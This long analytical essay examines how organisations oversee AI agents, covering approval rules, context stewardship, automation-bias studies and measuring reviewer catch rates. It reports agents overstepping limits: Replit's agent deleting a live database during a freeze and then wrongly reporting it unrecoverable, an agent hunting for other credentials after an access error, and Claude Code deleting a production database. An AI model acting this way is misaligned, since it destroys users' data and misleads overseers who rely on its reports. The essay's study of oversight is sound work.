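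Anthropic's data on Claude Code give somewhat more support to the idea that an agent can itself decide which cases to refer to a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

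The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If that is roughly right, an organisation could require approval for irreversible actions without slowing down much else. But the actions came from many kinds of agent, almost half of them writing software, and the share would probably be much higher at a company that uses an agent to email customers. Claude made the estimate with access only to the context around each action. It also classified the sessions in the rest of the study, because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented researchers from reading them.

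Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent, and such a rule would make it less convenient to use, which is a reason to want independent replication, though the company lists most of the alternative explanations itself. It also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can test code before they release it. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

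### Why an instruction is not a limit

A company that lets an agent act alone has to be sure that the agent cannot exceed its limits. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

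According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin had given the agent a file of standing instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. In effect, this was a written approval model. SaaStr's own account says he also gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live database, and when a query made the database appear empty, the agent ran a command on it without asking. An unexpected situation like this ought to trigger a referral, but nothing in the system forced one.

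The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). If he had relied on the agent's report, he might have given up on fully recoverable data. The agent also produced a message saying that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the message is poor evidence of the cause.

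The Stack was sceptical. It pointed out that Lemkin never published his full prompts, that "production" overstated what was a quickly built test project, and that Replit's documentation already described the rollback. These are fair reasons to doubt that the incident was as dramatic as it sounded, and the harm was small. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

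An instruction to an agent makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model processes the instruction as text along with everything else it receives. A limit in the connected system applies whatever the model produces. For example, if the agent's login has no permission to delete records, the database rejects the command. The garden centres could write "never pay more than £10,000 without approval" in the agent's instructions, but they should also have the bank reject any larger payment from the agent's account unless a named employee has released it.

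Such a limit has to cover every login the agent can reach. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent ran into an access error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. At the garden centres, a £10,000 cap on the agent's own account would achieve little if the agent could open a file containing the finance director's password.

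Within days, Replit began separating the database used for building an application from the one that holds live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Replit can recover a live database for seven days after someone deletes it by mistake. Changes to the structure of the data still reach the live database when the user publishes a new version, but the system first flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test it on a copy, and waits for approval. Replit has therefore kept human approval for the step that can do the most damage. However, it markets the product to people who cannot program, and some of them will have to decide whether to approve a flagged change to a database they do not understand.

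## The case for making context the main human job

A reviewer at head office approves the £6,300 payment to the pottery because nobody has told them about the cracked pots. No referral rule catches the payment either, for the same reason. On the third view of oversight, people should put most of their effort into telling the agent what it cannot find out for itself, and they help most by doing so before it acts. They also need to recognise work that looks correct but is wrong for their organisation.

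### Jones's three tasks

Nate B. Jones, an AI strategy commentator and former product leader at Amazon Prime Video, calls this work "contextual stewardship". Marq AI Wiki's *Your AI Agent Fails 97.5% of Real Work. The Fix Isn’t Coding*, a write-up of an episode of his programme from March 2026, lists a steward's three tasks: keeping a mental model of the system, putting that knowledge into a form machines can use, and judging when technically correct output is wrong for the organisation.

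Keeping a mental model means knowing how the parts of an organisation affect one another. The garden centres' buyer might know that the warehouse records a delivery when the lorry leaves and that nobody opens the crates until days later. Someone in accounts who sees "delivered" could easily assume that a colleague has looked at the goods.

For the second task, Jones relies mainly on what engineers call evals, which are tests of whether an agent does what somebody who knows the work would want. He uses the word both for tests run beforehand and for checks made while the agent is working. He complains that most companies write none, or leave them to junior staff, who can tell whether an output is correct in general but don't know what would make it wrong for their company.

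Jones illustrates the third task with examples from outside engineering. An agent can compare a supplier's contract with the company's template and miss an informal understanding about payment terms that somebody reached over dinner three years ago. Another can write a competent marketing campaign in the wrong tone for customers with whom the brand had a crisis eight months earlier. Somebody who knows the history has to check the agent's work, so Jones's steward is also a reviewer.

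### The database Grigorev lost

Jones's main example is Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website. According to Marq AI Wiki, he reused the course platform's cloud setup to save a little money each month. He had recently changed computers without moving the configuration across, so the agent found nothing it recognised and began building everything from scratch.

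Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and asked it to remove the duplicates. But it had unpacked an archive from his old computer that contained the definitions of the real course platform, and it deleted everything at once instead of one item at a time. This destroyed the live database, with 1.9 million rows of student data, and the backups disappeared too. Recovering the data took him 24 hours and an emergency upgrade to his Amazon support.

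In Jones's account, each of the agent's steps was logical, but it lacked information that only Grigorev had about which resources were live. Jones suggests checking that a cloud resource has no production label before destroying it. Somebody would have to attach those labels first, which is the sort of work he wants stewards to do.

Other measures would also have worked. As with the Replit database, a login without permission to delete would have stopped the agent. Grigorev has since combined a firm limit with the approval model: he took away the agent's permission to execute commands, and he now reviews every infrastructure change himself. His case is good evidence that missing context can turn a reasonable request into a disaster, but it gives little reason to think that supplying context is the best protection.

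Jones also compares two tests of AI agents. In the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, agents attempted 240 freelance projects, such as 3D modelling and data analysis, that took people 29 hours on average. The best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Models of the same class came close to expert quality on GDPval, an OpenAI test that supplies the brief, the format and a description of a good result.

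Jones attributes the difference to context, but the freelance projects may have been longer and harder. The freelancers were also outsiders who knew little of their clients' history, although they could presumably ask questions. Newer models have come out since, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The argument for stewardship doesn't depend on that figure, because even a much more capable model would have no information about a phone call that nobody recorded.

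Jones added two qualifications in April 2026. In *Your Agent Produces at 100x. Your Org Reviews at 3x* (2026), he argued that organisations also lack the capacity to check what agents produce, so he does not think context is enough by itself. In *The Real Problem With AI Agents Nobody's Talking About* (2026), he described the bottleneck as people's ability to articulate their tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but have not written down and often cannot state fully.

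Agents sometimes lack context about what the organisation wants. Mosher (2026), in *Organizational observability*, an article for the software consultancy Test Double, argues that most agent misalignment starts in organisations that have not made their intent visible. For example, managers might tell an agent to pay suppliers promptly without deciding whether an early-payment discount matters more than keeping cash until the end of the month. The agent will then decide for them, perhaps differently from one invoice to the next.

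### Stanford's different use of the phrase

*Context Stewardship*, an essay that Stanford Law School published in February 2026, uses almost the same phrase for the different problem of what an AI system may infer by combining sources. Suppose an assistant has permission to read someone's calendar, email and customer record. It could combine a medical appointment, a mention of test results and an insurance tier to infer a health condition that none of the three sources contains. The organisation approved access to each source separately, without considering what the assistant could infer from them together.

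The essay's other example involves no obviously sensitive data. An assistant sees that a senior engineer is submitting less code, has blocked out several midday slots as "personal", and has been reading the company's pages on share vesting and non-compete terms. Without being asked, it infers that the engineer may be about to leave.

The proposed remedy is Inference Boundary Mapping, a document that specifies which inferences the system may draw from each combination of sources, and for what purpose. Technical staff identify what the system could infer, and lawyers and compliance staff decide which of those inferences fit the purpose of the access. The organisation writes the document before deployment and revisits it periodically. The essay also recommends limiting a system to the sources it needs for a task, even if it has access to more, and acknowledges that no advance review will anticipate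 every inference from fifteen sources.

The two ideas can conflict, because Jones wants agents to have more information about an organisation, while the Stanford essay recommends giving them only what the task requires. Suppose the garden centres' buyer always pays one self-employed grower within a week because the grower is having medical treatment and cannot wait for the money. The agent needs the instruction to pay her within a week, but not the reason. Jones's advice to record the reasons behind decisions would put her illness in a file the agent reads, and the agent might repeat it in an email to somebody else. The steward could record the instruction and note that the buyer knows the reason, without stating it.

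### How the garden centres would do it

The work begins with finding knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Alex (2026), in *55% of employers regret AI-driven layoffs*, summarises a newsletter post in which Jones proposes a "context gap audit", with questions about unwritten rules and the history of relationships. A buyer who habitually holds a pottery's invoices may not think to mention it when asked about unwritten rules. Showing the buyer last year's invoices and asking which ones they wouldn't simply pay would probably work better. Refunds and disputes with suppliers are also worth going through.

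*Fragments* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a similar idea for software teams. Agents would draw on a linked collection of incident data and reports on past failures. The collection would hold some of the knowledge that senior people use to fix live systems, for when those people are unavailable.

Next, someone writes the knowledge down. For the pottery, the rule might be: "Hold each invoice until the buyer confirms that someone has opened the crates and the pots are sound." The entry should also give the reason, the date and the name of the person who can waive the rule. The reason helps in cases the rule's author didn't foresee, such as an invoice from the pottery for printed catalogues, which don't need checking for cracks. Because the agent might still ignore the instruction, the company should also have the payment software enforce a hold on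 the supplier's record. If the rule appears beside the invoice on screen, the clerk reviewing it at head office will have a reason to refuse the payment.

Where people record the context can matter too. At Theory Ventures, an investment firm, agents rewriting investment memos could lose important decisions. *Steer AI Writing With Footnotes for Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes the firm's solution, a format called Subtext that attaches an author's clarifications and open questions to individual sentences without changing the sentences themselves.

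The company can then turn past mistakes into test cases. In one test, everything on a pottery invoice matches but the crates are still shut, so the agent should hold the payment. In another, the invoice is the same but someone has opened the crates and found the pots undamaged, so the agent should pay. Without the second test, an agent that held every invoice would pass. The company should run each test several times, since an agent can treat the same invoice differently each time, and should use a copy of the payment system that cannot reach the bank. It could also plant the first invoice in the reviewers' queue, since the buyer can supply cases that a test designer at head office would miss.

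Each rule also needs an owner. The buyer should own the pottery rule, because the buyer talks to the pottery and will hear if it starts packing its crates properly. If nobody owns the rule, the company may keep paying a reliable supplier late for years. The owner needs the authority to change the rule or stop payments, and time set aside to do it. According to Marq AI Wiki, some senior staff resist writing tests because they fear the company will then dismiss them. Jones replies that the tests stop working once the people who understand them have gone.

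Finally, the steward reviews the agent's behaviour after each change to the model, its tools, its instructions or the business. Jones warns that it is hard to predict what changing one part of an agent's setup will do. For instance, a new rule about terracotta pots might lead the agent to hold another supplier's invoice for terracotta tiles. The company should therefore rerun all its tests, including those unrelated to the pottery, and add a new one whenever a mistake gets through.

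A better model may also need different instructions. MIT IDE's *Improving Employee Skills with AI* describes research in which people's changes to their prompts affected the results, while misaligned automatic rewriting of prompts could undermine the gains from a better model. The steward therefore has reason to check any instructions that another AI system has rewritten.

The procedure depends on agents following what people write and on people keeping those instructions current, and neither is certain. It also covers only what somebody at the company already knows. If a different supplier starts sending cracked pots next month, the agent will pay that supplier until someone complains.

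### What 17 developers did

The most detailed evidence on what people do before an agent runs comes from software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 experienced developers, conducted at Microsoft in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, 12 used them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers chose heavy users because they expected less experienced people to have the same difficulties in a more severe form.

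They found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work. The first is setting controls, such as a list of things the agent may never delete or a file of standing instructions. One participant called that file "the most important asset" and constantly improved it, while others hardly changed the settings. Participants mostly steered agents through individual prompts, and several felt they had little control over what an agent did. One used an agent that another team had set up, and did not think their own team could choose the model.

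The second is joint planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan together, or the developer breaks a large task into small parts that are easier to test. Some developers wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. One participant had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

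Participants found planning hard for the reason Jones gives. They did not always know how much they needed to tell an agent, and they sometimes had to spell out things that were obvious to them, such as the programming language. One participant compared writing a good prompt to writing a coherent story in about 15 seconds.

Live monitoring, the third form, was rare. Most participants never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and one participant had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This is a problem for the exception model, whose supporters want people to watch the agent and step in.

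Participants talked most about the fourth form, later review. One read and approved every line of code for serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was harder because participants had not written the code. One spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed one fault, participants felt they had to check everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

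To cope, participants used four shortcuts in later review. They checked the agent's plan instead of the code, assuming the plan accurately described what the agent had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for anything that looked odd. And they trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One participant released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

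At first, one of the two researchers who analysed the interviews saw these habits as risky, and the other saw them as a way of coping. They eventually called the habits imperfect but necessary, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That may be true, but some of the shortcuts would fail badly at the garden centres. If the plan and the tests both leave out the agreement with the pottery, a reviewer who checks only those will miss it too. Having a second agent check the first won't help if both lack the buyer's knowledge, because both will approve the payment.

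### What the interviews support

Dhanorkar and colleagues give good reason to think that a lot of oversight happens before an agent runs, and that describing oversight as approving or interrupting omits much of the work. Participants sometimes said that their configuration and planning were meant to prevent failures they had seen before. But the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which the researchers acknowledge shaped their four categories. The study cannot show how developers in general divide their time.

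Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The other five described similar experiences, but most participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools. For production software, they usually delegated small tasks that took an agent a minute or less. The researchers suspect that this is why so few participants watched the agents live, and say that keeping tasks small also made later review easier. The agents also dated from the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Jones was describing runs of an hour or two as typical, according to Marq AI Wiki. People may have to oversee these longer runs differently.

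The interviews do not show that preparation is enough. The researchers did not count the mistakes that planning prevented or the ones that reviewers missed, and the developers who planned carefully still reviewed the results. The person who planned a task was also usually the one who checked it, an advantage the garden centres lack.

The first shortcut suggests a risk in relying on context, because people who have prepared an agent well may check it less. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat the effort that developers put into planning as further evidence that developers let the plan stand in for the agent's work. Suppose written rules cut the garden centres' wrong payments from 20 a day to 15. If reviewers still stop 40% of them, nine get through instead of 12. But if reviewers relax because they know the buyer has briefed the agent, and stop only 20%, 12 get through, as before. To detect this,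 the company would have to keep planting errors in the queue after the rules are in place.

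## Do reviewers notice when the agent is wrong?

However an organisation adopts agents, someone eventually has to check their work and notice mistakes. Studies of people checking automated advice have had mixed results. In some, reviewers overruled the system more often when it was wrong than when it was right. In others, they could not tell good advice from bad, or did worse than the system would have done alone.

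### Automation bias and rare mistakes

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A clerk at the garden centres will make this mistake if they never look for duplicate invoices because the agent hasn't reported any. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a clerk approves the £14,200 payment to the compost producer without opening the delivery records. The research reviewed in the paper suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a system too much, and that people rely on it less when they have to answer to others for a decision.

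The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system make a mistake may ignore it afterwards, even when its advice is useful. A clerk who distrusts the agent might refuse most of the wrong payments but also many correct ones, which would delay payment to suppliers. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of skill, because a skilled reviewer refuses wrong payments far more often than correct ones.

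Rare mistakes are harder to catch, partly because looking for them so seldom turns one up. If 20 in every 1,000 payments are wrong, a clerk who spends two minutes on each payment will come across a mistake about every 100 minutes. If a better agent got only two in every 1,000 wrong, the clerk would work for more than 16 hours between mistakes, and most people would start to look less closely long before then.

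Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice about effort. A recruiter receives a machine's assessment of a job candidate and either follows it or makes the effort to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking reduces that value by C, then checking is worth 1 − C, while following the machine is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore checks only when the machine's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

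Suppose every payment is equally likely to be wrong, and a clerk at the garden centres thinks checking is worth the effort only if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If the agent gets 10% of 1,000 payments wrong, the clerk checks them all and stops all 100 mistakes. If it gets only 2% wrong, the clerk checks none and all 20 mistakes go through, so the company makes more wrong payments with the better agent. This result assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which it would not do for the payment to the pottery. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain if checking only improved accuracy.

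Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that as AI systems become more reliable, employers may find it harder and more expensive to pay people to stay alert.

### Experiments in which people checked badly

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick out the candidates who were good at maths. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no help or recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The two imperfect algorithms were prediction models that software engineers had built for an earlier study, not language models. Recruiters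 knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters without help made the right decision 72.3% of the time. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a critique of the experiment, gives the figure as 75.4% for those with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% for those with the better one. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored the recruiters on a ten-point scale that took account of their confidence. The group with the weaker algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The clearest difference was in time. Unaided recruiters averaged 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better algorithm spent no longer, while those with the weaker one spent about ten seconds more.

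The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people spend less time on their work when they believe a system is very accurate, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result. Even the difference in time may have another cause. Collins points out that the instructions described the better algorithm in warmer terms, as well as giving a higher figure for its accuracy. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's figures do not show that, since the recruiters with the better algorithm did slightly better than the unaided ones.

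Collins points out that the recruiters made the better algorithm's results worse. On its own, it would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points because they overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Even when the algorithm was always right, recruiters scored only about 85%, although they had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. But the applications contained little evidence of how good the applicants were at maths, so the recruiters had almost nothing to check the algorithm against.

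People also have trouble spotting advice that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. According to the abstract published by the European Commission, participants were equally likely to follow a system that discriminated and one programmed to be fair. According to an early account by EU Policy Lab (2024), they largely ignored the advice. Both findings can be true, because people who ignore most advice can ignore good and bad advice equally.

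This is a different failure from automation bias, and the task may partly explain it. A bank employee who sees the system recommend against lending to one woman cannot tell whether it would have approved a man with the same income and debts. Discrimination usually shows up only when somebody compares many decisions, which is an auditor's job. Changing the system had more effect than relying on the overseers. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

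Language models can also write reasons for their advice, which might help reviewers find flaws in it or might just persuade them to accept it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 between April and June 2024. Their 228 participants screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Each participant worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per entry.

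People's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they had not seen it, 73% when they had, and 75% when they had also seen its rationale. The rationale mattered most for subjective judgements, such as whether an entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, people made the same decision only 24% of the time unaided, about 44% with the recommendation alone, and just over 55% with the rationale as well. The rationale made no clear difference on factual questions, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The effects were mostly similar for experts and non-experts.

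GPT-4 may have been right, so more agreement with it doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that people with either kind of AI help chose better entries than people without it. Those who saw GPT-4's written reasons agreed with it more often than those who saw only its recommendation, but their choices were no better. There were also some signs that the reasons led them to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

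### Field studies with better results

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a system's mistakes comes from a software fault. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a predictive model that uses official records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. For a time after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw the wrong score for some reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Green cites this study as a contrary result.

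The screeners corrected for many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher recalculated score for investigation, but only around 30% of the others. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices. The county provided services in response to more than half of the investigated reports whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

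They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports the model had flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. That difference is small, but the 57% isn't a rate of missed errors, because some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation for reasons the model did not consider.

The screeners do not seem to have discovered the fault, but they did not need to, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. A screener who heard something alarming could order an investigation whatever the score was. They were not ignoring the model, since the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the launch.

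De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the screeners' working conditions to test what helped them. They think the screeners benefited from having access to the original information and from having made these decisions before the model existed. If so, staff who start after the launch may not do as well. The researchers are also unsure whether the model's lack of explanations helped. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have discouraged screeners from looking at the records.

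*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports more mixed results from an American teaching hospital. The researchers studied 40 radiologists in three departments, observing them at work for more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019. AI tools helped the radiologists to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine the age of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks and gave no reasons for their results. Radiologists in all three departments formed their own judgement before clicking to see the tool's result.

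The tools often disagreed with the radiologists, who found this confusing and frustrating. Only those diagnosing lung cancer took the results into account regularly, while the others mostly ignored them. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to "AI interrogation practices", the ways radiologists examine a result they can't explain. Lung cancer radiologists use CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices. When a tool marks a white spot they had not noticed, they can scroll through the slices to see whether it is part of a blood vessel, change the contrast, or compare it with an older scan. The other two departments used mammograms and X-rays, which allow a different and probably narrower range of checks.

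The study is better evidence of which radiologists engaged with the tools than of whose diagnoses were right. It also shows that a tool's agreement can be reassuring. One radiologist felt "very comfortable" ruling out lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, when neither she nor the tool had found any. That confidence is justified only if the tool is likely to catch what she misses. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring explains that people fail to account for how much an AI system's information overlaps with their own. If the garden centres' agent and clerk rely on the same incorrect order record, their agreement is very weak evidence that the order is right.

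### What the better reviewers had

It is hard to correct advice without something to compare it with. The call screeners and the lung radiologists had information from outside the system they were checking. The recruiters had applications that revealed little about maths, and the lenders and hiring managers could not see discrimination in a single case. GPT-4's reasons were most persuasive on subjective questions, where the screeners had no fact to look up.

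Forming a judgement first probably helps people resist bad advice, but it did not make the radiologists use good advice. Radiologists in all three departments formed a judgement first, and two of the departments mostly ignored their tools. The radiologists who benefited could also investigate when they disagreed with the tool. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in tasks, stakes and the accuracy of the systems.

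None of these studies tested an agent. The systems gave advice about one case at a time, and in most of the studies the reviewer could examine the case too. An agent may take dozens of steps, and the reviewer may read only the agent's own report of them. A call screener has heard the caller, but somebody approving an agent's email may never have spoken to the customer. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than a human in the loop, and discuss auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. The developers who took an agent's plan as a record of what it had done gave up much of their independent information. But many of an agent's actions leave records that a reviewer can check.

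The systems were also older than the agents that companies now use. If newer models make fewer mistakes and give more convincing explanations, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. An organisation that wants to know what share its own reviewers catch will have to measure it.

### Why an approval rate reveals so little

Companies can easily count how often reviewers approve an agent's work, but they learn almost nothing from this about how well the reviewers check it. Suppose one of the garden centres' reviewers catches 90% of the 20 wrong payments and mistakenly objects to 1% of the 980 correct ones. The reviewer then refuses 18 wrong payments and about 10 correct ones, and approves about 97% of the 1,000 payments. Another reviewer could catch far fewer of the wrong payments, refuse more of the correct ones, and have the same approval rate.

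| Reviewer | Wrong payments refused (of 20) | Correct payments refused (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 10 | 97.2% |
| Poor | 8 | 20 | 97.2% |
| Refuses 28 payments at random | about 1 | about 27 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A manager looking at approval rates would see no difference between the careful reviewer, who lets two wrong payments through, and the poor reviewer, who lets through 12. The reviewer who approves everything has the highest rate and could easily look like the one who causes the fewest delays. A manager who knew that 2% of the payments were wrong would be suspicious of a 100% approval rate, but a company that knew exactly how many payments were wrong would have less need of reviewers.

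Setting a minimum number of refusals wouldn't solve the problem either, because reviewers could meet the target by refusing payments at random. Following up each refusal would help more, because it would show that 18 of the careful reviewer's 28 refusals were justified, compared with 8 of the poor reviewer's. But it wouldn't show how many wrong payments each had approved.

### Planting known errors

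A better measure is the catch rate, which the garden centres could find by planting errors, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. This technique, called threat image projection, also gives screeners regular practice at finding weapons they might otherwise never see at work. The fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental version of the same test.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer stops 18 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the reviewer stops 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. At two planted errors a day, the garden centres would need 50 working days to reach 100. They should also calculate a separate rate for each type of mistake. A reviewer who stops 48 of 50 payments without a delivery note, but only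 2 of 50 that resemble the payment to the pottery, has an overall catch rate of 50%, which is far from the rate for either type (96% and 4%).

Under the exception model, the company should plant the errors before the referral rules apply, so that the test also measures how many of them the rules refer. If the rules refer 12 of the 20 wrong payments and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the company stops about 11. A reviewer who saw all 1,000 payments would have to catch only 55% of the wrong ones to do as well.

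Checking two extra payments takes up little of a reviewer's day. It takes more work to prepare convincing cases, keep them out of the accounts and make sure the bank never pays one. Reviewers may resent the tests, particularly if managers use them to punish people. They may also learn to recognise planted payments, perhaps from odd-looking invoice numbers, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

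Planted errors can also make reviewers more attentive, because they raise the chance that any given payment is wrong. In Dell'Acqua's model, two a day would not be enough to do this for the clerk who checks only when more than 5% of payments are wrong. That clerk would need to face 32 planted errors a day on top of the 20 real ones, and care about them as much as the real ones. A company that planted that many would learn how well its clerks check when mistakes are common, but they may check less well once the tests stop.

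In some settings, planting errors in live cases would be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to run a randomised trial of misleading scores on real reports of child abuse. An agency could invent reports instead, but the researchers warn that people may behave differently when they know a case is hypothetical. The invented reports would so have to pass for real ones, and staff would spend time on them that they could have spent on real children.

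### Remedies

A popular proposal is to ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests it, as did several of the screeners whom Lane and colleagues interviewed after their experiment. Lane and colleagues did not test it, and they point out that it could take more time and mental effort. The hospital study is the closest thing to a test, but it has no comparison group because every radiologist judged first.

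The garden centres would lose much of the benefit of having an agent if a clerk had to match every invoice to its order independently. Instead, the clerk could do this only for the largest payments and a random sample of the others, without seeing what the agent had proposed. Comparing the two answers would then reveal some of the agent's mistakes and some of the clerk's.

Lane and colleagues tested written explanations and found no evidence that people made better decisions with them than with a recommendation alone. They suggest that a system should give direct, factual reasons on objective questions, with references to the application, and more tentative reasons on subjective ones. For an agent that pays suppliers, a link to the delivery note would probably be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the payment is correct.

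It is also unclear whether telling people a system's accuracy and letting them practise with it helps. Dell'Acqua's experiment can't show this, because all the recruiters with an algorithm had both. Even so, those with the better algorithm did worse than it would have done alone. Dell'Acqua suggests that some organisations might do better with a less accurate system, because people would pay more attention, but his results are too weak to justify that. At the garden centres, a less accurate agent would certainly make more mistakes, and the company would be relying on its clerks to become alert enough to catch the extra ones.

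Moehring proposes training AI tools to focus on information that the person is not already using, so that each can correct the other. He also suggests training people to combine uncertain evidence better, though he considers this hard. An agent designed this way might leave the clerk to compare prices and quantities while it searches material the clerk rarely has time to read, such as old emails in which a supplier disputes a bill.

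## Can an organisation's context be written down and kept current?

One sentence in the supplier's record would have been enough to put the £6,300 payment to the pottery on hold. Some people think most missing context is like this, and that better records and agents with better memories will solve the problem. Others argue that people can't put some of what they know into words, and that much of the rest changes before anyone updates the record.

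The makers of coding agents advise developers to write a context file, which holds standing instructions and facts that an agent reads before it works. Several of these agents can also generate the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code, contain one.

### Knowledge that people cannot easily state

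The doubts are much older than AI agents. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. The garden centres' rule about the pottery depends on this kind of knowledge. The agent must hold each invoice until the pots are sound, which the buyer checks by tapping a few and listening. The buyer could add to the rule that a cracked pot sounds dull, but a clerk who had only read that would probably pass some cracked ones.

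Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made a similar argument about software in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). He thought programmers' real product is a theory of their program, meaning an understanding of how it relates to the work it supports, why each part is as it is, and how to change it when needs change. In one of his cases, a new team was extending a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The team had full documentation and could ask the original programmers for advice, but it still proposed changes that ignored design features the documentation discussed at length. Naur concluded that newcomers need to work alongside people who already have the theory.

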